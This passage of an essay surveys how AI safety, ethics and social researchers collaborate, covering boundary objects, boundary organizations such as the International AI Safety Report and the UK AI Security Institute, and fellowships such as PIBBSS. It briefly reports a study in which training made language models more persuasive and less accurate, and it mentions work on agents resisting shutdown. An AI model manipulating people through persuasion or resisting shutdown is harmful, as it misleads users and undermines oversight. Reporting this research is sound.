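In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to serve as a negotiating artifact in AI regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which a developer can test an AI system under a public authority's guidance, and the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one. The software is meant for three groups who would meet there: AI developers, outside technical experts who test systems, and the authorities.

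The authorities know the law but often have little technical expertise, while developers struggle to turn legal requirements into engineering tasks. Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. The researchers' example is a system that detects objects with 99% accuracy, which may be good enough for a security camera but not for a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians.

The researchers developed the tool in three rounds. In the first, they described the concept to ten people from all three groups at a technology conference. Only the technical people really understood it, so the researchers planned a simpler way for regulators to see the results.

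In the second round, they showed a working prototype to 40 people at an AI festival, mostly developers and technical experts, and to 60 people at a workshop for authorities and European AI initiatives. Participants mainly complained that the tool still concentrated on technical testing. Some lower-risk systems would need only simpler checks, and some organisations wouldn't know how to classify their system. The researchers responded by adding checklists and a form on which developers describe the system's purpose, its users and how people will oversee it.

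Landa-Oregi and colleagues presented the improved version to 30 people in a conference session and discussed it individually with another 40. Technical and non-technical users both liked it, especially the shared dashboard and the common format for many different tests. Landa-Oregi's team concludes that the groups had enough information but lacked a common way to make sense of it.

The study is better evidence about how to design such a tool than about whether it works. The researchers collected informal feedback and analysed their own notes from the discussions, and confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing quotations. No one has used the tool in a working sandbox. People who watch a demonstration have little reason to argue, so the study couldn't test what happens when a developer wants approval and an authority has doubts.

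The most useful negotiation seems to have happened while the researchers were designing the tool. Regulators' reactions changed its contents, and an engineering team working alone might have stopped at the technical tests. The finished version, with its forms and catalogue of tests, looks more like a set of ordinary boundary objects. If so, a research team that downloads another group's template will miss much of the benefit, because its members won't have argued about what should be in it.

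### Cooperation that hides a disagreement

An object that lets groups cooperate without agreeing also lets them avoid a disagreement they ought to have. Star and Griesemer noticed this at the museum, where focusing on how to collect animals tended to push aside disagreements about evolution and other larger questions. This did little harm there, because collectors could label a sparrow correctly whatever they thought about evolution.

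Sharing a text worked less well for Lee's museum team. The curators wrote a long text about dogs and believed it was the plan for the exhibition. The educators treated it as source material and thought it was their professional duty to shorten and simplify it. One curator was stunned that whole concepts seemed to be changing or disappearing, and the curators fought this for the rest of the project. The shared text had let both groups start work, but it had also hidden their disagreement about who was in charge.

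Something similar may be happening in research on AI risk. More than half of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored high for combining safety and ethics ideas had little or no discussion of the two communities' disagreements. The scores are uncertain, and some of those papers may have had no relevant disagreement to discuss. Still, a shared framework does not show that its authors have dealt with their differences.

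Whoever designs a boundary object can also settle a disagreement without anyone else noticing. Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argues that creating a boundary object is always to some degree an exercise of power. For example, if an incident form has a box for financial loss but none for loss of political influence, researchers will find many financial losses in the data but no record of lost political influence.

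Whether a hidden disagreement does harm depends on what people will use the object to decide. In the benefits example, the engineer and the legal scholar may agree that 60 people a year will wrongly lose their money. If the main claim said only that the agent was "acceptably safe", both could sign it while approving different systems. The engineer could sign because human officials make more mistakes, and the legal scholar could sign believing that the agency would compensate the victims. Writing down the limit of 50 before the tests begin makes them argue about this while they can still change the design.

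In other cases, a team can leave a disagreement open as long as everyone can see it. For example, two researchers may disagree about whether a chatbot harmed a user by agreeing with a false belief, and an incident database can include both classifications. But a regulator deciding whether the chatbot may stay on the market can't act on both.

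## Boundary organizations

A boundary object works only as long as both groups keep using it. If engineers stop filling in an incident form, or officials stop reading the results, it may be nobody's job to fix the problem. A boundary organization is a lasting body whose job is to fix such problems. *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston, 1999) introduced the idea to explain how an American government office could serve both politicians and scientists.

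Guston's account is about the boundary between science and politics. Research on AI risk has to cross that boundary and also one within science, between technical and social researchers. An organization can manage one of them well and the other badly.

### Guston's criteria

Governments pay for research they can't easily judge. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Guston, Issues in Science and Technology) describes this with principal-agent theory, in which a principal (here the government) delegates a task to an agent (the researchers) who knows more about it. The principal may choose the wrong agent (adverse selection) or fail to notice when the agent shirks or cheats (moral hazard). For decades after the Second World War, the US government mostly trusted scientists to be honest and assumed that useful products would follow from their work. By the early 1980s, scientific misconduct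 cases and a weak economy had led Congress to doubt both assumptions.

The idea also draws on work by sociologists of science, who had found that scientists and officials continually negotiate where science ends and politics begins, and that blurring the line can improve policy. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepts this but warns that scientists may then start to behave like politicians, or politicians may present a choice about values as a technical result.

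Boundary objects help to keep the line stable, but only while people on both sides consent to use them. An organization can offer more. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for a boundary organization:

- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes a reason, to create and use boundary objects or standardized packages.
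- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

Many committees and conferences meet the first two criteria. Far fewer are accountable to both sides, and Guston's explanation of why boundary organizations last depends on that accountability.

### How two principals can keep a body stable

Guston's original case is the Office of Technology Transfer at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the 1980s, new laws gave research institutions and their scientists rights to inventions that the government had paid for. The office helped NIH scientists patent their inventions and find companies to license them, and it employed lawyers and marketing experts as well as scientists.

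In this account, a patent is a boundary object. Scientists can use it to prove they made a discovery first or to earn royalties, and politicians can count it as evidence that public money produced something. The office therefore had to satisfy both. Scientists could have stopped bringing it their inventions if it had pursued patents that were of no use to them, and politicians would have had less reason to support it if it had ignored Congress's wish for commercial results. Both sides benefited from the office, and either would have lost that benefit by taking it over or closing it.

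A drawback of the arrangement was that patents and licence income are a narrow measure of whether research is useful. Guston wanted later boundary organizations to use broader measures.

Answering to two principals can keep an organization neutral, but it doesn't guarantee that the organization will survive. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, answered to a board of both Democrats and Republicans. According to Guston and colleagues, it negotiated the parties' differences separately for each study and produced reports that either party could use. A new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

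The Health Effects Institute is perhaps the most useful model for AI, because it stands between a regulator and an industry. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't trust car makers' research on exhaust fumes, and the car makers disputed the science behind the EPA's rules. An EPA official and an engine company executive proposed an independent institute, to which the EPA and the industry each contributed about $3 million a year. The two sponsors approved the board members, and the board then acted independently. One expert committee chose and oversaw the research projects. Another reviewed the finished work, and the institute published the reviewers' criticisms with the results.

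These cases show that such bodies can exist, but they are weak evidence that the design improves policy. Guston and colleagues called their workshop a "plausibility probe" and didn't formally test whether boundary organizations help useful knowledge reach policymakers. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that the Health Effects Institute's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness, a problem that accountability hadn't solved.

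### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The institute's problem fits a test that Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, developed from studies of water, farming, fisheries and weather forecasting. They argue that decision makers will act on information only if they see it as having enough of three qualities:

- *Salience* is relevance to a decision that someone actually has to make, at the time they have to make it.
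- *Credibility* is whether the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- *Legitimacy* is whether the process that produced it was fair and took account of the interests and views of those concerned.

Each quality must reach a threshold, and more of one can't make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was meant to serve, and they largely ignored it. The thresholds also differ between audiences. State officials may trust a groundwater survey because the state's best geologists carried it out, while local landowners reject it because the geologists don't know the conditions on their farms.

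Raising one quality can lower another. Suppose a finance ministry commissions a forecast of how many jobs AI will replace. If its officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more salient to them, but outsiders may suspect that the ministry steered the result. If the researchers work alone, the forecast may look more credible but arrive too late for the budget. Inviting unions and employers would make the process fairer, though they might turn it towards questions that the ministry can't act on. The qualities can also support each other. A union might know which tasks employers have already automated, so including it could make the forecast more accurate as well as more legitimate.

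Cash and colleagues' best example comes from southwest Nebraska, where farmers were pumping water out of an aquifer faster than rain refilled it. Farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists supplied the modelling and peer review, university researchers combined hydrology with agronomy and economics, and local technicians measured the wells. The manager of the local water district and the county extension agent, who connects farmers with university research, coordinated the groups and translated between them.

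The extension agent answered both to the university, which employed the agent, and to an elected county committee, which helped set priorities and could recommend hiring or firing. By the late 1990s, water districts in parts of Texas were ready to restrict pumping, but they had few ties to universities or federal scientists. They had no model that could persuade local people or show which restrictions would work.

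This is one of the few cases in this literature where natural scientists and economists built something together because outsiders needed the answer. The comparison with Texas is suggestive, but the two states also have different water laws and institutions. The same problem arises with forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. A centre that connected American forecasters with water managers on Pacific islands produced forecasts that people used. Southern Africa had no such centre, and farmers there often got forecasts too late, but they might also have lacked the money to act on a forecast that came in time.

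A later paper from the same research programme, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts are more likely to be effective when they strengthen all three qualities at once, but Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for balancing them. The test is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because when officials ignore a report, an observer can nearly always find a quality it lacked. To use the test properly, researchers would have to ask the intended readers about all three qualities before anyone knew whether the report had any influence.

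### Criticisms of the concept

Guston developed his account from American institutions, where people broadly agree on which bodies are scientific and which are political. Clark Miller, who had studied the body that advises the United Nations climate negotiations on science, argued in *Hybrid Management* (2001) that this account does not hold internationally. Countries disagree about who counts as an expert and which political institutions should decide, and both can change during the negotiations. As a result, there are more than two worlds, and none is stable enough to act as a principal in Guston's sense.

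Miller therefore emphasized continual management more than a fixed structure. An organization may have to combine scientific and political elements, take such combinations apart to expose their assumptions, redraw the line between science and politics, and coordinate work across several settings. Miller's definition, which Dave White of Arizona State University quotes, covers "social arrangements, networks and institutions" that mediate between science and politics. This definition fits international work better, but it drops the requirement of accountability to both sides, so almost any advisory network meets it.

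John Parker and Beatrice Crona found a different problem in boundary organizations inside universities (*On Being All Things to All People*, 2012). Such a centre must satisfy more than two groups, whose demands conflict. It must support research both within and across disciplines, meet short deadlines while pursuing long-term goals, and give advice without losing its independence. Parker and Crona describe managing these tensions as continuous work, because satisfying one group may disappoint another. A university centre on AI risk would probably have the same problem. A ministry might want a briefing within a month, while a young economist at the centre needs an article in an economics journal to get a permanent job.

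The term has also become vague. Karin Gustafsson and Rolf Lidskog's review, *Boundary Organizations and Environmental Governance* (2018), found that it is popular but doesn't refer to a particular structure or explain how to run such an organization. Researchers often apply the label to a body they already want to study. Calling an AI institute a boundary organization therefore reveals little unless someone checks who can hold it to account.

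### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts. The second came out in February 2026.

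Computer scientists have the largest role in the International AI Safety Report, but senior advisers to the 2025 edition also included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The 2026 edition discusses effects on jobs and human autonomy as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. However, it covers these topics mostly separately. Removing the discussion of jobs would not change the analysis of cyberattacks, so the report is closer to multidisciplinary than to interdisciplinary research.

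Governments take part mainly through an advisory panel. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members for the first edition. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says and don't recommend policies. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this protects credibility but somewhat reduces salience, since a minister choosing between two laws won't find a recommendation in the report. The obvious precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Cash and colleagues recount that participants from developing countries questioned its early work because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

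The AI report has given governments with very different views a common summary of the evidence. Officials can use it as a briefing and researchers can use it as a list of open questions, which makes it a plausible boundary object. Answering some of those questions requires social researchers. Bo and colleagues point out that the gaps listed in the report include records of how much harm deepfakes cause and experiments on how AI manipulates people. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo's team that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

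Timeliness is harder for a yearly report on a technology that changes every few months. The writers published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 to reduce the delay.

The report misses one criterion, a distinct line of accountability to science. Governments choose the panel, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides the secretariat. The writers care about their reputations, and outside experts review drafts, but no scientific academy or association appoints the chair or can demand a correction. Accountability to governments is also loose, because they can't veto the text. This independence probably makes the report more credible. But it also means the report lacks the firm accountability to both science and governments that Guston thought kept such bodies stable, and a government that dislikes its conclusions can withdraw.

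### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI systems and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Much of its work is technical, such as testing whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks. Its research agenda also includes human influence (how AI systems persuade or manipulate people) and societal resilience (the effects of AI as it spreads through society).

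The institute's persuasion research shows what employing both kinds of researcher can achieve. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), from the institute and several universities, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The team used different training methods and prompts to make the models more persuasive, then measured how much a conversation changed people's opinions. Some training methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

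Neither side could have done this study alone. A political scientist who used only finished products couldn't have separated the effect of training from that of model size, and an engineer without the opinion experiments would have had to guess which training methods made models persuasive. The study therefore meets the definition of a shared problem, and it supplied some of the evidence on manipulation that the International AI Safety Report called for. But one team's good result doesn't show how often the institute's technical and social researchers work together.

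The institute fails the test of accountability to both sides because it answers only to the government. When ministers renamed it, they also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both topics are central for many AI ethics researchers, who had no formal way to object.

A boundary organization can be part of a government, as the technology transfer office Guston studied was. But that office needed the inventions of NIH scientists, and academic researchers have less power over the AI Security Institute. They can turn down jobs and joint projects, which may hurt the institute but won't change its remit. AI companies have more leverage, because the institute depends largely on their voluntary cooperation to test models before release.

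One possible remedy, modeled on the Health Effects Institute, is a board that ministers and research organizations jointly approve and that then chooses the research topics without further interference. This would probably increase the AI institute's legitimacy among researchers, but it might reduce its salience. Ministers may listen to the institute partly because it works on problems they have chosen, and it can handle secret information that an independent board might not be allowed to see.

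### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a non-profit that tries to bring research communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. Roytburg and Miller, whose study of co-authorship appeared in the association's proceedings in July 2026, describe its community as explicitly positioned between safety, ethics and alignment.

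IASEAI has given technical safety and AI ethics researchers a place to meet, which they previously lacked. The main AI ethics conferences attract relatively few technical safety researchers, while IASEAI draws many, along with people from companies, non-profits and governments. Bo and colleagues therefore recruited most of their survey participants from its 2026 conference. A paper about both communities can also reach both through the conference proceedings.

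IASEAI fits Guston's definition only loosely. Officials attend its events, but it does not answer to a government as its principal. Stretching the concept to treat safety and ethics as the two worlds would still require the association to be accountable to each separately. Even a conference balanced between safety and ethics might include few economists or political scientists.

The balance between safety and ethics may also be poor. Experts whom Bo and colleagues interviewed appreciated meetings of this kind but felt that the community still reflected safety more than ethics. A governance researcher with over ten years' experience said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another expert, who studies the social side of AI, thought the attempt at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues describe the opportunities for bridging as superficial.

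Only two people are quoted on this point. Those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in research with human subjects, which many technical safety researchers neglect, so they may have been harder to please. But the complaint fits Guston's theory, which predicts that an organization will favor whichever side it depends on more. The Health Effects Institute addressed this risk by taking equal funding from each sponsor. The National Academy of Sciences later advised it to relax that rule and find more sponsors, so equal funding isn't the only solution, but IASEAI has no obvious safeguard of this kind.

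The association also seems to lack staff who mediate between researchers after the conference ends. An academic in Bo's study had trouble finding a way into research on human-centred AI, and said that connecting its experts with people interested in the subject "is not easy". A conference can introduce such people over a few days, but staff at the Health Effects Institute brought separate research groups together and stayed in contact with them throughout their projects. In Nebraska, the extension agent and the district manager were part of an effort that had begun in the 1970s.

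## Translators between fields

The county extension agent in Nebraska knew both the farmers and the university's scientists, could explain each side's work to the other, and was paid to do so. Few people have all three advantages. A broker is someone whose position in a network connects separate groups, like the authors who link AI safety with AI ethics. A translator understands two fields well enough to restate each field's questions and results in terms the other can use. An integration specialist is employed to help a team combine its fields.

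A professor who writes one paper with an economist and another with a machine-learning researcher is a broker, even if those two never hear of each other. A lawyer who has studied machine learning can translate between the two fields, but has nobody to translate for if she knows no one at an AI company. A funder can pay for training or a job, but not for a position in a network, because that depends on whether other people are willing to work with someone.

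### What brokers gain

Brokers, whose contacts span otherwise separate groups, tend to do well. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), the sociologist Ronald Burt studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. The brokers among them earned more, received better evaluations and had more ideas that senior managers thought valuable. Li, Liao and Yen found something similar among 137 information systems scholars in *Co-authorship Networks and Research Impact* (2013). Of the network measures they tried, betweenness mattered most for citations, and it is also the measure used in the map of AI safety co-authors.

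This doesn't show that appointing a broker would improve a team. Successful researchers get invitations from many groups, so they may become brokers after their work is cited. People who write more papers also tend to have higher betweenness, as with the AI safety authors. Burt's managers already had their contacts, which a newly appointed broker may lack.

Brokering may also benefit the broker more than the groups. Suppose one person is the only connection between 50 technical and 20 social researchers. All 1,000 shortest paths between the two groups run through that person. If four people connect the groups equally well, each carries 250 of those paths. Each is far less central than the single broker was, but the groups are much harder to separate. A funder who wants technical and social researchers to keep talking should therefore prefer many less central brokers to one highly central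 broker.

### Trading zones

Groups can also communicate without a translator if both learn a little of a common language. In *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of twentieth-century physics, Peter Galison called the places where this happens trading zones. He took the idea from anthropology. Two peoples can agree on how to exchange goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean, and they often develop a pidgin, a simplified language that is good enough for trade. If the contact lasts, the pidgin can become a creole, a full language with native speakers.

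One of Galison's examples is the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developed radar during the Second World War. Its physicists thought in terms of electromagnetic fields and its engineers in terms of circuits. The physicists learned to describe a complicated microwave component as an equivalent circuit, which the engineers could use in their calculations without solving the field equations.

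An engineer and a legal scholar would need only a small pidgin to write the safety case for an AI agent that recommends decisions on benefit claims. They could exchange error rates and appeal rates once they agreed on what counts as a wrongful rejection. But a pidgin covers only what its users have thought to exchange. If some claimants stop applying because they distrust the automated system, neither rate will include them, and somebody who knows both fields is more likely to notice the omission.

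*What holds AI safety together?*, a student paper, also calls AI safety a trading zone, where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while each keeps its autonomy. This describes the exchanges reasonably well, but co-authorship data can't show whether the groups have developed a common language.

### Talking like a physicist

A translator between fields needs more than a pidgin, a simplified shared language. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do research in a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about it without practising it. They argue that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long period.

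Collins tested this on himself. Since the 1970s he had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he had never worked as one. In an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to pick out the real physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two chose Collins.

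Collins, Evans and colleagues also used this design, called an imitation game, with colour-blind people in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, and judges had trouble telling them from people with normal colour vision. The judges found it much easier to identify people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind, presumably because few of the pretenders had spent much time listening to colour-blind people.

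The test was small, with nine judges and one sociologist, and if the two judges who made a choice were guessing, there was a one-in-four chance that both would pick Collins. The result is still good evidence that someone can learn to talk like a physicist without doing physics. The time involved is less encouraging, because Collins had been around these physicists for about three decades, more than a hundred times the length of a three-month fellowship. A useful translator probably doesn't have to pass for an expert, but this experiment doesn't show how much less fluency is enough.

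A translator also has to help each field understand the other. Collins could discuss gravitational waves with physicists, but that doesn't mean they learned any sociology from him.

### Finding out what the other side assumes

People are most likely to misunderstand each other when they use the same word without realising it has two meanings. In *What can interdisciplinary collaborations learn from the science of team science?*, a summary of lessons from a 2018 conference, Spitzer recommends checking that collaborators mean the same thing by the words they share, and gives "bias" and "objective" among the examples. Both words cause confusion in work on AI. A machine-learning engineer may use "objective" to mean the function that training optimises, while a sociologist may hear a claim to be impartial.

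The Toolbox Dialogue method is meant to reveal such differences. Team members first rate how much they agree with statements about research, such as the claim that science must start from a hypothesis. They then discuss the statements with a facilitator and rate them again. A team studying AI risk might add the statement that a benchmark score is evidence about real-world harm. An engineer and an anthropologist who both marked "agree" could discover that one meant strong evidence and the other meant very weak evidence.

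Evaluations of the method have mostly measured what participants report. *How to Talk to Strangers* (Schnapp, Rotschy and colleagues, 2012) describes its use with health research teams. Most team members said afterwards that the workshop had made them more aware of their colleagues' knowledge or views. The method's developers helped write the paper. Changes in the answers themselves are hard to interpret, because a good discussion might bring people's views closer together or reveal that they never agreed. Awareness at the end of a workshop also falls far short of integration. A better test would compare the later work of teams that did and didn't hold the dialogue.

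The method costs an afternoon, though, so a new team has little to lose by trying it.

### Making integration a career

In *Integrate the integrators! A call for establishing academic careers for integration experts*, Hoffmann, Deutsch and colleagues (2022) argue that universities should create permanent posts for people who specialise in combining fields. They define integration experts as academics who lead, manage, assess or advise on integration, ideally throughout a project. Translation is one of nine roles they list for these experts, along with others such as mediating conflicts, evaluating the process and contributing their own ideas.

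Their requirements for an integration expert are more modest than Collins's three decades might suggest. The expert needs interactional expertise in the fields involved and what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, which is experience of doing research in a field, though not necessarily one of the project's. For example, a former chemist who manages a team of economists and engineers can draw on her own experience of failed experiments.

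Their most detailed example is Wings, a research programme on water and sanitation systems that work without a conventional network of pipes. It combines engineering, health psychology, geography and planning. Its two leaders ran workshops in which the team worked out how such systems might change the water sector, and they themselves looked for connections between the disciplines before and after each meeting. They had to learn the workshop method, run the sessions and read widely enough to contribute to the research, and the workload was much higher than they expected.

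Universities often treat this kind of work as administration. Hoffmann and colleagues held a workshop with 47 participants at a conference in Gothenburg in 2019, and one participant called taking up the career "academic suicide". Another said their university trained integration experts on the job and then lost them because it had no permanent posts. Hoffmann and colleagues want funders to pay for such posts and make integration an explicit condition of grants.

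The workshop is decent evidence that these careers are difficult, but not that teams with an integration expert do better research, since nobody compared them with other teams. The participants had chosen to attend a session about a new profession of integration experts, and some considered themselves members of it. The paper's authors also lead and study this kind of work.

Hoffmann and colleagues also describe how their proposal could backfire. If integration became a discipline with its own departments and journals, its members might spend their time with each other instead of with the fields they were supposed to connect. The rest of a team could also leave integration to the expert. For example, an economist has less reason to learn what a training run is if a colleague will work with the engineers.

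### Fellowships for philosophers and social researchers

Several programmes give researchers from other fields a few months to learn about AI risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. According to the center's *AISN #28* (2023), by the end of that year they had written 21 papers and had started two books, three workshops at philosophy conferences and a special issue of a journal. The center later raised its count to more than 25 papers.

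Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, and part of the money paid for a technical workshop and competition prizes. The grant therefore provided at most about $119,000 per fellow, which seems reasonable for seven months and two papers each if the papers are good.

The number of papers is a poor measure of translation between fields. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 papers and drafts, nine of them single-authored and only one with contributors from the Center. Some took up technical questions directly. Elliott Thornley, for example, proved theorems about why it is hard to design an agent that lets people shut it down, and Jacqueline Harding wrote about what it means for a language model to represent something. These philosophers had evidently learned a lot about AI, but a count of their papers doesn't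 show whether engineers used the results.

Two other results are more promising evidence of contact between fields. The special issue received over 30 submissions. A dozen fellows could not easily have written that many, so the fellowship probably interested philosophers who had not taken part. The fellows also won $50,000 for a workshop to connect technical and conceptual researchers.

The fellows were already academic philosophers, and at least some kept university posts. Cameron Kirk-Giannini, who co-edited the special issue, is an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark. Philosophers who return to a department can teach students and review papers, which may spread the knowledge further than working at an AI safety organisation would.

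In 2026 the Center ran a similar programme for economics, law, international relations and neighbouring fields, the subjects most relevant to structural AI risk. It was about the same size and ran in San Francisco from June to late August. Applicants didn't need experience of AI research, and fellows chose their own questions. They had to produce a substantial interim result by the end, such as a step towards an article or a lecture series for others in their field.

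Three months is a short time to learn how AI systems work, and seven of the eight guest speakers the Center announced were professors of economics, law, political science or international affairs. The philosophers had heard from 13 speakers, at least four of them AI researchers. The economists may have learned just as much from the Center's own engineers over lunch, but the programme looks better designed to build a community of social researchers who study AI than to train people who can work with engineers.

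### PIBBSS

The fellowship founded as PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, pairs researchers from other fields with mentors in AI alignment. Its first round, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors and lasted 12 weeks, after a six-week reading group. In a review of that round, the organisers judged that six to ten fellows had made interesting research progress and counted three to five lasting collaborations. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

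Despite the name, few fellows studied social systems. About two came from economics and one from computational social science, compared with five philosophers and roughly a dozen natural scientists and neuroscientists. The organisers wrote that they had "underperformed" at attracting people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and similar fields. They also thought the fellows had produced too little that others could read, partly because academic careers reward finished papers over early drafts.

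The second round lasted three months and had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Nora and Dusan (2024), who organised it, report that fellows had about three years' more research experience on average and that the research was better. Most of the research again concerned natural systems. For example, fellows studied whether methods from neuroscience can help explain neural networks, and what can be learned from army ants about groups of AI agents.

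In one project that connected law with AI risk, Gabriel Weil proposed using liability law to make AI developers pay for creating risks too large to insure, including through punitive damages. To apply his proposal, a court would need engineers to determine which failures of an AI system show that a much worse failure could have happened.

The organisers' view of the results became less favourable over time. Nora, who had co-founded PIBBSS, wrote in a comment on Ryan's *Why I funded PIBBSS* that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy" with the concrete research outputs. Many theories had seemed promising but never led to a prediction testable on a real system. She wanted empirical machine-learning researchers to make up 10% to 15% of each cohort, partly because their presence improved the group. This suggests that a programme for translators may work better if it also admits some of the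 empirical researchers they are supposed to talk to.

By mid-2026 the fellowship had over 73 alumni. PIBBSS (2026) lists Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard among their later employers, but gives no numbers for each. Fellows from 2023 also later taught university courses on AI safety and joined smaller research organisations. The current cohort of about 20 is in Cape Town until February 2027.

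These careers show that people from other fields can enter AI safety. They don't show how many would have entered it without a fellowship, since applicants already wanted to work on AI and the organisers picked the best of them. Comparing the last people admitted with the first people rejected would give a much better estimate, and any fellowship that keeps its applicants' scores could make this comparison.

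A fellow who takes a job at an AI company may also stop being a translator. A neuroscientist who spends five years studying language models could become an excellent machine-learning researcher and lose touch with neuroscience. These fellowships all bring people from other fields towards AI, so a machine-learning researcher who wanted to spend three months in a finance ministry or a political science department would need a different programme.

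### Language models as translators

Language models can rewrite a machine-learning paper for an economist within seconds. Researchers have often judged such rewriting by readability scores, which depend on features such as word and sentence length, but a readable text can still give the reader the wrong idea.

In the 2025 paper *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues measured understanding directly by giving 4,563 people original or simplified versions of 31 texts and asking multiple-choice questions. The share of correct answers was 3.9 percentage points higher among readers of the simplified versions. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical texts and 3.8 points for texts on aerospace and computer science.

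In *Are LLM-Generated Plain Language Summaries Truly Understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues compared summaries of health research written by language models with summaries written by people. Their 150 participants rated the two kinds about equally, but understood the human-written ones significantly better. Automated quality measures didn't match the participants' judgements. A team that asks an economist whether a model's summary was clear could therefore get a misleading answer.

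Both studies tested general readers rather than researchers from another discipline, and current models are much better than those of early 2025. Current models can probably explain terms well to members of a mixed team. An economist who reads "objective" in a paper can ask a model what it means there, and can keep asking without embarrassment. A model is less help to an economist who thinks the meaning is obvious and doesn't ask.

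A useful experiment would test whether economists understand a machine-learning paper well enough to work with it, as a joint project requires. Economists would plan a study that uses the paper's results, some with help from a language model and some without. Machine-learning researchers could then check the plans for mistakes.

### Relying on a few people

Co-authorship networks are weak evidence that AI risk research depends on a few people, but the dependence is easier to see inside organisations. Two people, Nora and Dusan, organised most of the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, and their combined hours equalled one and a half full-time jobs. A year later Nora left to work on a British government research programme, as Nora announced in *New executive team and board*. Dusan and a colleague, Lucas Teixeira, took over. The fellowship continued, but it might not have if both organisers had left.

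If only one member of a team understands both economics and machine learning, nobody else can tell when that translator has explained something wrongly. Spitzer warns against building a team around one star because the team loses the questions that others would have asked. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise suggest that a small group sharing the integration work may be better than one person doing all of it.

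Even one more translator makes a large difference. Suppose each has an 80% chance of staying for another year. The chance that at least one of $k$ translators is still there after three years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8^3)^k$$

which is 51% for one translator, 76% for two and 88% for three. The calculation assumes that people leave for unrelated reasons. If all three are on the same grant, they may well leave together when it ends.

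## Social researchers inside technical laboratories

A translator can explain a technical decision to social researchers, but often hears about it only after an engineer has made it. Embedding is meant to solve this problem by placing a researcher from one field inside the daily work of a group from another. A sociologist embedded with engineers, for example, would attend their meetings and see their plans while the plans could still change.

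Embedding differs from consulting, ethics review and parallel social research. A consultant answers the questions a team asks, but the team may not know what to ask. An ethics board decides whether a study may go ahead, usually before it starts, and has little to do with the daily work. A parallel programme studies the science from outside, with its own staff and questions, even if the same funder pays for both.

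In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* (2007), the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett argued that collaboration in the laboratory takes more than observation, advice or oversight, because both social and technical researchers have to adjust their basic work habits.

### The genome project's ethics programme

The best-known parallel programme belonged to the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that part of its budget would pay for research on its effects on society. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) describe the funding in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*. The programme's grants received 3% of the NIH genome centre's budget at first and 5% from 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum.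 The Department of Energy, the other American sponsor, spent 3% of its genome budget on similar work. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, the two agencies had spent about $76 million on this research.

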